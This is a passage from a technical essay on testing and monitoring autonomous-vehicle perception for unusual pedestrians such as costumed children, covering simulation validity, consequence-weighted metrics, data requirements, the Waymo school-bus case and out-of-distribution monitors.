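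*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both errors in an experiment with a small model car. In an unfamiliar room, a camera-based driving network left the track in all three real runs but in none of the three simulated ones. On a difficult course in the room where it had trained, it failed all five simulated runs and none of the five real ones. A second system, which found obstacles with a depth sensor, failed four of eight real runs and no simulated ones. When given the obstacles' true positions, it succeeded in every real and simulated run, so perception had caused the real failures.

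They also tried mixed reality, in which software draws simulated objects into the live sensor data of a moving car. This produced as many failures as the real tests did in all three cases. The samples are tiny and the car drove indoors, but the approach would suit costumes well, since a real taxi could drive down an empty street while software adds the person in the dinosaur costume.

Generated video seems better at ranking conditions than at predicting failure rates. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compared predictions from generated video with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. To test unusual conditions, the team edited a picture of the scene to change the background, add a small or large toy, or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up, then rebuilt the scene with real props. The video predictions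 correctly ranked unfamiliar objects as the most disruptive change, followed by backgrounds and then toys, but the predicted success rates were too low. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though this is based on only four kinds of change.

Other generators err in the opposite direction. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the video models it used for comparison often overestimated robots' success, and *WorldGym* (2025) significantly overestimated a robot policy's performance when the robot's actions included added random noise. Developers therefore can't apply one standard correction to all generators.

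*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.983 across six robot policies. However, the generator only had to predict the outcome of the action sequence that each policy had already produced. The policies never had to interpret generated images, so the result provides little evidence about testing perception.

In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 aerial images covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. Three types of vehicle detector, trained on three real datasets, tended to perform poorly on the same kinds of scene, notably urban and industrial areas, in both generated and real images. A robotaxi developer could similarly use generated scenes to decide which costumes to test on the track first.

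Proving a miss rate below 0.5% is much more demanding. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports that an existing detector, run on a generated copy of a standard set of driving scenes, reached 82% of its score on the originals. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), results on rendered and real pictures of car interiors agreed 89% of the time over 53 pairs. Differences this large would obscure a miss rate of 0.5%.

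Some conditions, such as low sun, are probably harder to simulate than others. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce.

A model may give similar outputs on real and generated images while relying on different parts of them. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested for this by searching for a small change to each image that shifts the model's output by a set amount. They treated the altered pixels as the decisive evidence. They compared 96 real road images with counterparts from ten generators, using three models, for a total of 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of these, the generated image ranked well for appearance and for agreement with the model's output on the real image, yet the decisive evidence differed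 markedly. For example, a model might detect the dinosaur in a generated scene because of an artefact around its outline, but miss it on the street. Their method is noisy, and they did not test whether such mismatches lead to errors on the road.

### Combining simulated and real tests

Simulation can still reduce the amount of real testing if developers measure how well the two agree. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run the simulator on the same n drives that they tested for real and on k additional ones. The estimate is

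mean(F) + β × (mean(G′) − mean(G))

where F is the real result, G is the simulated result for the same drives, and G′ is the simulated result for the additional drives. If the simulator indicates that the real drives happened to be easier than the others, the formula corrects for it. The factor β depends on how closely F and G agree. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

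where ρ is now the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ = 0, the simulator contributes nothing. If ρ = 1, each simulated drive is worth as much as a real one.

For cars at intersections, the correlation for the distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and 138 real drives plus 781 additional simulated ones gave as much information as about 807 real drives. For a four-legged walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation added almost no information. The car simulator reconstructed drives that had actually taken place, so it may be less accurate for invented scenes.

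The method also estimates averages, whereas a safety requirement often concerns rare failures. If 138 real crossings include no miss, F is zero every time, so there is no correlation to measure and no number of simulated crossings can improve the estimate.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

A miss matters more if the child is close and the car is fast. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, build this into a score for models that label every pixel. The usual score, intersection over union, divides the number of pixels correctly given a label by the number that either the model or the annotator gave that label. They multiply the errors by a weight w:

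weighted score = correct / (correct + w × (missed + false))

In their illustration, the same error gives an unweighted score of 0.47 for any object, but the weighted score falls to 0.37 for a person close to the car.

Distance is a crude weight because it ignores speed. Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, is more informative. A child 20 metres ahead is 1.5 seconds away from a taxi travelling at 48 km/h and 4.8 seconds away at 15 km/h. But time to collision also misses some risks, such as a child waiting at the kerb, who isn't on a collision course until they step out.

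Some of the other weights that Breitenstein and colleagues propose could work against safety. One gives errors more weight where the model was unsure, so a child whom the model confidently overlooks counts for less. Another gives more weight to labels in unusual places, but it uses the model's predicted label. If the model labels the child as road, the error gets little weight because road usually appears there.

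The order of the missed frames also matters. Suppose a taxi is travelling at 48 km/h on a dry road, its camera records 30 frames a second, and a child comes into view 40 metres ahead. The taxi covers 0.44 metres per frame and needs about 26 metres to stop, by the stopping-distance formula of Vassilev and colleagues. It can therefore still stop in time if the detector misses the child in about the first 31 frames. If the detector misses 40 of the 90 frames in the approach and the misses are scattered, the taxi will probably stop in time. If the same 40 misses all come at the start, the detector reports the child at 22 metres and the taxi hits the child at about 25 km/h.

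Scattered misses can still be dangerous, depending on how later software uses the detections. For example, a tracker that requires three detections in a row will never confirm a child whom the detector finds only in every other frame.

Developers can combine distance, speed and missed frames by calculating the impact speed for each test crossing. For the same taxi, the impact speed is 11 km/h if the first usable detection comes at 25 metres, 32 km/h at 20 metres, and 45 km/h at 15 metres. Developers should report these speeds separately for each costume and light level.

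## Adding training data for conditions that are missing

If tests show that a taxi's model detects children in inflatable suits too late at dusk, even though the suits are plainly visible in the recordings, more training examples may help. Developers should first write down what those examples must contain, because a request for "more Halloween pictures" could be met with photographs of adults in other costumes at noon.

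### Writing a data requirement

In the stop-sign example for BSI, Hawkins groups data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Hodge and colleagues use nearly the same list, but in their overview of the development process they list robustness instead of relevance. The right-hand column shows Hawkins's requirements adapted to costumes.

| Property | Road signs (Hawkins) | Costumed children |
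|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the vehicle's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads | Recordings come from the taxi's own sensors and show costumes that local children wear |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Each costumed person has the label "pedestrian" and a box around the whole suit |
| Balance | Every sign has the same number of samples | Every type of costume has the same number of crossings |
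| Completeness | Samples cover each viable combination of weather, light, obscuration and damage | Each type of costume appears by day, at dusk and at night, walking, running and standing still |

Meeting the requirements takes some compromise. Hawkins's images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera than the target vehicle's. Hawkins removes the signs that don't apply in the UK, and accepts the camera because it performs comparably and has the same resolution. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the sensor's position as its example of relevance, to exclude images of the road taken from very high or very low positions.

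A relevance requirement can also exclude too much. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that responds to pedestrians, allows at most one pedestrian in each image. That may suit a system with a narrow ODD, but it would exclude images of people walking together, such as groups of trick-or-treaters on Halloween.

Balance is the easiest property to meet on paper. Hawkins had too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so merged them into a single class. This is probably harmless for deer and cattle signs, since a car responds to both in much the same way. But if developers merged all costumes into one class, they could meet the balance requirement with 500 witch costumes and no dinosaur costumes.

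Balancing also changes the frequencies that the model learns. In the earlier example, a dim shape that children produce four times as often as bins or shrubs had about an 8% chance of being a child on a normal evening. A model trained on equal numbers of children and other objects would put that chance at 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and the vehicle might brake for shrubs all year. Developers can correct the model's output if they know the real frequencies. Hawkins advises against balancing the verification data in the same way.

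### Staged sessions

In October 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had children stand around its parked cars at its Mountain View headquarters to give the sensors and software extra practice, according to Korosec's *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (2015). Google said its software treated children as less predictable than adults, whether or not they were in costume.

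In a staged session, developers control the costumes and lighting and know who is inside each suit. However, the session requires parents' consent, staff and a venue, and it yields few costumes for the money. Recording from parked cars keeps the children safe but misses what a moving taxi's camera would capture, such as a small figure growing larger over several seconds. Developers can record from a moving car on a closed track, using adults or mannequins instead of children, but an adult in a costume doesn't move like a six-year-old.

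By 2019 the project had become Waymo and was using data from ordinary driving. Waymo said its 10 million miles on public roads were helping it teach its system to detect pedestrians with widely varying appearances. It published video from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes, and said that when a car met something like a group of them dancing on a corner, the system detected something unusual and drove more cautiously. Waymo still had trained drivers to catch mistakes, and promised they would be extra vigilant that week.

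Neither company published miss rates for costumed people from before and after it added the examples, so the two accounts show that developers foresaw the problem a decade ago, but not that the extra data helped.

### Searching fleet recordings

A large fleet may already have recorded the missing condition without anyone labelling it. Developers can search the recordings with a vision-language model, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when a picture matches a phrase. A search for "child in an inflatable costume" returns the pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the phrase.

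When the condition is rare, reviewers may have to sort through many useless images to find the useful ones. Suppose 1,000 images out of 10 million show a costumed child, and the search returns 90% of those along with 1% of all the others. Reviewers receive 900 useful images and about 100,000 useless ones. If they search only 10,000 images from residential streets on Halloween evening, and 1 in 20 shows a costumed child, the same search returns 450 useful images and 95 useless ones. Filtering by date and location can therefore help more than using a better model. But developers who search only among objects that the detector labelled "pedestrian" will never find the children it missed. Unexplained lidar clusters, which Li and colleagues used to find unusual objects, are a better place to look.

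*Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, describes a more automated version. A tool called Meteor looks for failures in millions of hours of recordings and proposes a reason for them. It then writes search queries for a wider class of similar scenes and checks whether the system performs poorly on those too. If it does, Meteor selects examples for training.

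In the company's illustration, the driving system had failed to detect some road hazards. Meteor's hypothesis was that the model gave too little weight to small, low objects that blended into the road surface, were far away or had unusual shapes. A child crouching over spilled sweets might belong to the same class, but a search for costumes would not have found that case.

Meteor is designed to find recurring failures and ignore one-off events. That suits Halloween, which recurs every year, but it leaves out many of the rare events that worry Koopman. Mobileye doesn't report miss rates from before or after the retraining, or how often Meteor's hypotheses turn out to be wrong. The announcement also doesn't explain how the tool recognises a missed hazard in an unlabelled recording.

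### Altering and generating images

When Hawkins's dataset turned out to contain too few images with heavy rain, the remedy was to alter existing images. Hawkins used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, then checked random samples of the generated images. The usual fog model blends each pixel with the colour of the fog:

new pixel = t × old pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

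Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, a child keeps 55% of their contrast at 20 metres and 30% at 40 metres. The method takes little work, particularly if lidar has already measured the distances, and the old labels are still valid because nothing in the scene has moved. But the formula doesn't add the halo around a street lamp or the water on the lens.

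Adding a costume to recorded footage is harder than adding fog. Software that draws a dinosaur suit over a pedestrian changes the outline, so the original bounding box no longer fits. The pedestrian's walk will also look wrong unless the software changes it, and the lidar points will still match the original clothing.

Generating the whole scene avoids some of these mismatches. Mobileye's second tool, Genario, creates synthetic scenes around a failure that Meteor has confirmed, varying the obstacle's shape, size and position as well as the light and weather. The company says these scenes extend real data rather than replace it. Each extra scene should cost little, but a generator may draw unusual things badly because, like a detector that misses them, it was trained on few examples. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations of familiar things but bets that it won't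 be enough. If developers test the retrained model on real scenes, a flawed scene does less damage in training than in testing, where it could hide a failure.

### Labelling a person inside a dinosaur

There seems to be no published rule for labelling people in inflatable suits, so developers have to write their own. The label should be "pedestrian", because the vehicle's software uses it to predict what the object will do, and a child in a dinosaur suit still behaves like a child. With a label such as "animal" or "unknown object", the software might not predict that the child will use a crossing or follow a parent across the road. Annotators can record the costume as a separate attribute, so that testers can later measure performance on costumed people separately.

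An empty suit on a lawn should get a different label from one with a child inside, even though the two may look identical in a single frame. Annotators need to see the video before and after the frame, and some cases will still be unclear. If annotators guess "decoration" in those cases, they would train the model to ignore figures that might be children, so it's safer to mark the cases as uncertain and leave them out of training.

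Annotators also have to decide how large to make the box. Hawkins's rule for signs is that the box contains the entire object, even if something hides part of it. Under that rule, the box would contain the whole suit, including the tail and the air. To draw a tight box around the child instead, annotators would have to guess, because they can't see the child. The whole-suit box makes the person look larger than they are, which at worst gives them extra room.

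Labelling consistently matters more than which rule the annotators follow. Suppose one annotator draws a box of 100 by 200 pixels around the suit, and another draws a box of 50 by 130 pixels around the presumed body. The smaller box lies inside the larger one and covers 6,500 of its 20,000 pixels, so their intersection over union is 0.33, while many benchmarks require at least 0.5. A model that learned the first rule would fail a test labelled under the second, even if it found every child. Hawkins warns that labelling errors become more likely as the team grows and practices vary, and has all annotators train before they start.

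### Checking that the new model is better

A model tested on costumes it has trained on may have memorised them, so developers should set aside entire costumes before training, along with every recording they appear in. In Hawkins, the verification data also goes to people who took no part in development. However, the example uses artificially altered images for both training and verification. If the same software adds the rain to both sets, a model could learn to cope with artificial rain and still fail in real rain. Real images, or at least images altered with different software, make a better test.

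The old and new models should be tested on the same crossings. Suppose that over 600 crossings in unfamiliar costumes, the old model misses 40 children and the new one misses 22. The comparison depends on the crossings where the models disagree. If the new model detected 25 children that the old one missed, and missed 7 that the old one detected, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time, assuming the crossings are independent. If one popular costume accounts for most of the 25, the improvement may not extend to other costumes.

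Developers also have to check that the new model detects ordinary pedestrians as well as the old one did. Suppose the fleet encounters 2,000 costumed children and 20 million ordinary pedestrians a year. Cutting the miss rate for costumed children from 5% to 1% prevents 80 misses, but if the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians rises from 0.100% to 0.101%, the fleet misses 200 more people. In a test of a million crossings, that rise would add about ten misses to the original thousand, a difference that chance variation could easily hide. Running both models on the same crossings helps, but developers may never be able to rule out a loss that small. They should also test for false detections, since a model trained to detect people in skeleton costumes may mistake skeleton decorations on lawns for people.

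### The school buses in Austin

In the United States, drivers may not pass a school bus that has its stop arm extended. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars doing so. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), who runs defect investigations at the road safety agency NHTSA, asked Waymo in an email whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused the request (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

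Waymo had already updated the software on all 3,067 recalled vehicles between 5 and 17 November, according to its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. But the district recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

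The district also helped Waymo collect data on the buses' light patterns in various conditions. In January, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was reviewing the results and had seen "material improvement" since the software update. It also told CBS News that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and better than human drivers did. On 29 March 2026, Wired published Marshall's report on the district's attempt to help train the cars, under a headline that called the attempt a failure.

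Koopman cites the Wired report as a case where training to fix an edge case may not work, and speculates about why. Some developers now use end-to-end learning, in which a model learns to drive from sensor data with less hand-built structure in between. If such a model learns a bad behaviour, it can be hard to work out which examples would change it. In an earlier post, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman had already counted at least two failed attempts at a fix.

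The recall report points to a different cause. The cars slowed down or stopped for the buses, but sometimes drove on to clear the road because their software determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. If that is right, the fault lay mostly in prediction and decision-making, and thousands of extra images of flashing lights would have done little to fix it. This explanation doesn't account for the violations after the update, unless the update was incomplete.

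At least one of those later violations involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes the violation, which happened on 12 January. The car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car acted on that answer and drove past the extended stop arms. Better training data might have made the question unnecessary.

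The joint data collection may also have been too narrow. If the cars handled thousands of buses a week and failed at only a few, a session devoted to light patterns could easily have missed the traffic situations that led to the failures. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know whether the software had registered the lights as active when the car moved off in each violation. Developers should look for the same information before they pay for new data.

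On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out why the violations had continued (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police pursue it. Waymo has not said whether the improvement came from the district's data, other software changes or better remote assistance.

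## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

No training set can include every costume a self-driving taxi might encounter, so developers also add a run-time monitor, a component that checks whether the vehicle can still rely on its perception. Tests on batches of images may need a whole evening's recordings to detect that the streets have changed, but a monitor has to judge a single image or object within a fraction of a second, without any correct labels to check against.

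### Degraded, unfamiliar or wrong

Hodge and colleagues want such methods to identify invalid or anomalous inputs, model uncertainty, and unsafe outputs. Similarly, a taxi's camera may be degraded, its images may be unfamiliar to the model, or the model's output may be wrong. Any of these can happen without the others.

| Case | Sensor degraded | Input unfamiliar | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
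| A raindrop on the lens covers a patch of sky | Yes | No | No |
| Low sun hides a child, and the training data contain many such scenes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sharp picture shows a child in a dinosaur suit, and the model reports a pedestrian | No | Yes | No |
| The same picture, but the model reports nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| A van half hides a child in an ordinary coat, and the model reports nothing | No | No | Yes |

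The child's safety depends only on the last column, which is the hardest to check while driving. Developers mostly check for degraded sensors or unfamiliar inputs instead, but both are imperfect substitutes. A check on image quality would pass both dinosaur pictures. A check for unfamiliar inputs would flag the dinosaur that the model got right, but not the child behind the van.

### Scores from the model's outputs

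Most monitors for unfamiliar inputs compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. An early and still common choice is the maximum softmax probability. For each class c, the network produces a number z_c, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest class probability is low. But the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a detector without a giraffe class labelling a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

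The energy score uses the same numbers but keeps their overall size:

E = −log Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a network gives one object scores of 10, 5 and 5 for pedestrian, car and dog, and gives another object 5, 0 and 0. The largest probability is 98.7% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The second object has a higher energy, about −5 compared with −10, so it counts as less familiar. Energy therefore helps detect unfamiliar objects that produce weak responses in the network, but not a plastic skeleton that produces a strong response for "pedestrian".

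### Scores from distances

Other scores use the network's internal features. If f is the list of features for an object, μ_c is the average for class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², from the input's features to the mean of each class and keeps the smallest value. The covariance matrix adjusts the distance for normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 from the mean adds 9 to d² when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when it is 3.

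This score treats each class as a single cloud of points around its average, so it can fail badly when a class forms separate clusters. Take Koopman's dry and wet roads, and suppose that on one feature the dry roads cluster around 0 and the wet ones around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average for "road" is then 5, and the overall variance is 26. A damp road at 5 gets a distance of zero, while a typical dry road gets 25/26, or about 0.96. The monitor would therefore rate the damp road as the most familiar, even though the data contained no damp roads.

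Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by measuring the distance from f to the k-th closest training example, ‖f − f₍ₖ₎‖. By this measure, the damp road is far from every training example. However, the vehicle has to store and search a large set of examples, and a few mislabelled ones can make strange inputs look familiar, which is a reason to use a k greater than 1. Both distances also fail if the network has no feature that separates a green dinosaur suit from a hedge.

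Reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², requires a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image x to a short description and rebuilds it as x̂. Trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. However, smooth images are easier to rebuild than detailed ones, so a person in a white-sheet ghost costume can score lower than an ordinary hedge in full leaf. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues have proposed this score as a safety mechanism in a safety case. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2023), their paper, also cites simulator experiments in which two alternatives outperformed it.

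A vision-language model can compare the picture of an object with class names. If v is the model's list of numbers for the picture and t_c is its list for class name c, the score is the largest cos(v, t_c) over all the class names. Such models are trained on much broader data than a taxi developer's recordings, probably including pictures of dinosaur costumes. But the result depends on the phrases that developers choose as class names. A child in a dinosaur costume might match "toy dinosaur" better than "pedestrian".

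*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a variant that also checks the object's location. When the object detector reports a horse, for example, the monitor gives the word "horse" to SAM3, an image model that finds objects by name. If SAM3 finds no horse in the same place, the monitor marks the object as unfamiliar. At the reported setting, the monitor marked 5.00% of the detections on familiar data as unfamiliar and missed 6.56% of the unfamiliar objects.

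### Built-in and separate monitors

Softmax scores, energy scores and feature distances can be built into the perception network because they use values it already computes. They add little delay, but they can't recover information the network has discarded. An autoencoder or a vision-language model runs separately and takes the original image as input. This requires more computing power but makes it less likely that the monitor and the perception network will fail on the same input. They can still fail together, for example because an autoencoder trained on the same recordings as the perception network has the same gaps in its data.

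A built-in monitor's performance depends on which layer supplies its features. Lee and colleagues argue that layers built only to separate the known classes need not preserve what distinguishes an unknown object, so they take features from just before those layers. They report that, in two detectors with quite different designs, distances measured past this point quickly become worse at separating unknown objects from known ones.

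In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis carried out with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) tested a simple feature distance on a common object detector. The detector tended to perform worse as the distance grew, so the distance could serve as a warning signal. However, the street scenes came from a simulator, the disturbances were artificial noise, and the outliers that stood out clearly were unrelated pictures of animals. A child in a costume on a real street would be much harder to flag as unfamiliar.

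### A missed person has no score

The softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores were originally for image classification, where every image receives a label that can be scored. An object detector, however, discards candidates below its confidence threshold, so a monitor that scores only the remaining detections has nothing to score where the detector missed a child.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the standard benchmark for unfamiliar objects, a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K made no prediction at all in 59% of the test pictures from one collection and 45% from another. The benchmark's usual metrics ignore those pictures, so a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging the detector's wrong predictions, even if the detector overlooked a camel in the road.

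The rebuilt benchmark counts overlooked objects and groups unfamiliar objects by how much they resemble the known classes. Objects similar to a known class, such as a fox for a detector trained to recognize dogs, were easier to locate than dissimilar ones but more likely to be mistaken for a known class. If the same holds on a street, a detector is more likely to overlook an inflatable ghoul than to mislabel it. A person in a witch's hat resembles the ordinary pedestrians in the data, and classifying them as an ordinary pedestrian would do no harm.

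A monitor for missed people therefore needs a source of candidates other than the detector. One option is the lidar clusters that Li and colleagues used. A separate image model could also search the whole picture for people, instead of only checking the boxes it receives. A tracker provides weaker evidence. If the detector reported a child for two seconds and then stopped, the child is probably still there, but a tracker can't help with a child the detector never found.

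### Benchmark results

Researchers usually report two numbers. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar object scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar objects wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

PLUM, a score that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, had the highest AUROC of the methods they compared that use no external model. It starts with a Mahalanobis distance. Small boxes and boxes cut off by the edge of the image tend to get different scores from large, complete ones, even when the objects are familiar, so PLUM ranks each object only against familiar objects that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge. The giraffe that the detector took for a horse got a rank of 0.002,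 meaning that about 0.2% of comparable familiar objects looked as strange.

In their illustration, familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar objects average 2 higher in both. A single threshold for all boxes detects no unfamiliar large objects and gives an AUROC of 71%. A separate threshold for each size raises the AUROC to 92%. For a taxi, box size depends largely on how far away the object is, so a single threshold could work differently for near and distant children.

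| Familiar data | Unfamiliar objects from MS-COCO | Unfamiliar objects from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs) | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| BDD100K (driving) | 95.1% | 97.5% |

These AUROC figures don't establish that unfamiliar objects are easier to detect on the road, because the familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different image collections. MS-COCO and OpenImages are general photo collections, and Montoya and colleagues found that they resemble BDD100K less than they resemble PASCAL-VOC. A score could do well on the driving data partly by separating pictures taken from a car from other pictures. Lee and colleagues propose checking whether the score can separate the two collections using boxes that contain only background. If it can, it isn't measuring whether the object is unfamiliar. They also cite an analysis in which VOS, the 2022 method that introduced the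 benchmark, lost most of its advantage when familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same collection.

The benchmark also counts an object as unfamiliar only if its class is new, so it doesn't cover the child in the Halloween dinosaur suit, who belongs to the known class "pedestrian". A monitor that is very good at telling camels from cars may be poor at noticing pedestrians who look unusual, and nobody seems to have published a test of this with costumes.

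The 2023 study by Henriksson and colleagues is older but more relevant to driving, because all its test images came from cars. They took three networks that label every pixel in an image, all trained on one driving dataset, and discarded the pixels whose Mahalanobis distance was too large. The remaining labels were much more accurate, even on driving datasets from other places, but the discarded pixels had no labels. As an example of a safety requirement, they suggested a maximum error of 15% with at least half of the pixels still labelled. A taxi could hardly drive with half its view unlabelled, since that half might contain a child.

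### What no detector can do

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 proof that some versions of detecting unfamiliar inputs are impossible. They ask whether a method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance as the amount of data grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. Their necessary condition is, roughly, that a single detector can do as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

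That condition fails when the two overlap. Suppose a motionless human shape on a lawn appears in 2% of familiar scenes and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and nothing else in the image separates the two. Flagging the shape causes false alarms, and ignoring it causes misses. Flagging produces fewer errors overall only if more than 1 scene in 16 is unfamiliar, since 0.30 × 1/16 = 0.02 × 15/16. Familiar training data can't be used to estimate either the 30% or the share of unfamiliar scenes, so collecting more of it won't determine which rule is better.

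The theorems are less discouraging than they sound, because they require success against every possible kind of unfamiliar input in a given setting. Fang and colleagues note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the requirement that one fixed amount of data be enough for all cases. If the amount can vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive, but this is little help to a developer who has to decide in advance how much data to collect. These limits also make "detects OOD inputs" too broad a claim for a monitor. Developers can support a claim about costumes, fog or fallen trees if they have tested for them.

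### How many alarms are right

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones. The chance that an alarm is correct still depends on how common unfamiliar scenes are. The table shows this effect over 100,000 scenes.

| Unfamiliar scenes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
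| 1 in 5 | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |

If 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 5% of familiar ones will be wrong in about 98% of its alarms. A taxi that checks one scene every ten seconds would have 18 false alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.1% of familiar scenes while still catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

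Scoring each object separately makes false alarms more frequent. FPR95 assumes a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar objects. If a street contains 20 familiar objects and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Waiting for an alarm in several consecutive frames removes only some of these false alarms, because the same odd-looking bush may trigger the monitor in every frame.

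A false alarm about unfamiliarity can still be useful if it exposes a detector error. The figures for *SAM3-O2D2* are close to those in the example, with 5.00% of familiar detections rejected. In 4.73 of those 5 percentage points, the object detector had made a mistake, such as reporting the wrong class or an object that wasn't there. Only 0.27 points were real objects that SAM3 failed to confirm. If 1 object in 1,000 were unfamiliar, only about 2% of this monitor's alarms would concern an unfamiliar object, but about 95% would concern either an unfamiliar object or a detector error. These proportions come from a benchmark and would be different on a street, but they are a good reason to judge a monitor by the detector errors it catches as well as the unfamiliar objects.

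### Using the date to set the threshold

On Halloween evening, developers know in advance that unfamiliar scenes will be more common. Let L be how many times more likely a given score is for an unfamiliar scene than for a familiar one, and let π be the share of unfamiliar scenes. Raising an alarm is worthwhile if

L > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed one) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose a missed alarm is 100 times as bad as a false one. If 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the monitor should raise an alarm when L is above about 10. If 1 in 5 is unfamiliar, the threshold drops to 0.04, so the monitor should flag even scores that are up to 25 times as likely in familiar scenes as in unfamiliar ones. Nearly every scene would then trigger an alarm, so a scene-by-scene monitor would add little, and the company might as well plan a more cautious service for the whole evening.

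Even with the threshold unchanged, however, the alarms in the example rise from 5,090 to 23,000 per 100,000 scenes. If each one went to a remote assistant, the company would need four or five times as many assistants that night. A manager who is short of staff may want to make the monitor less sensitive, even though that is when its alarms are most often right.

The date should change only the threshold, and the reference set should stay tied to the detector's own training data. Comparing Halloween scenes with earlier Halloween scenes, as PLUM compares small boxes with small boxes, would keep the false-alarm rate steady, but it would also make costumes look normal even if the detector had never learned to handle them.

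The date can also be a poor guide to when children will be in costume, because some towns hold trick-or-treating on another day and a child may wear the dinosaur suit to the shops in March. It's safer to let the date make the monitor more sensitive than usual, but never less sensitive.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a monitor for degraded sensors, which detects when conditions such as glare, fog or dust have impaired the cameras' view and warns the driver.

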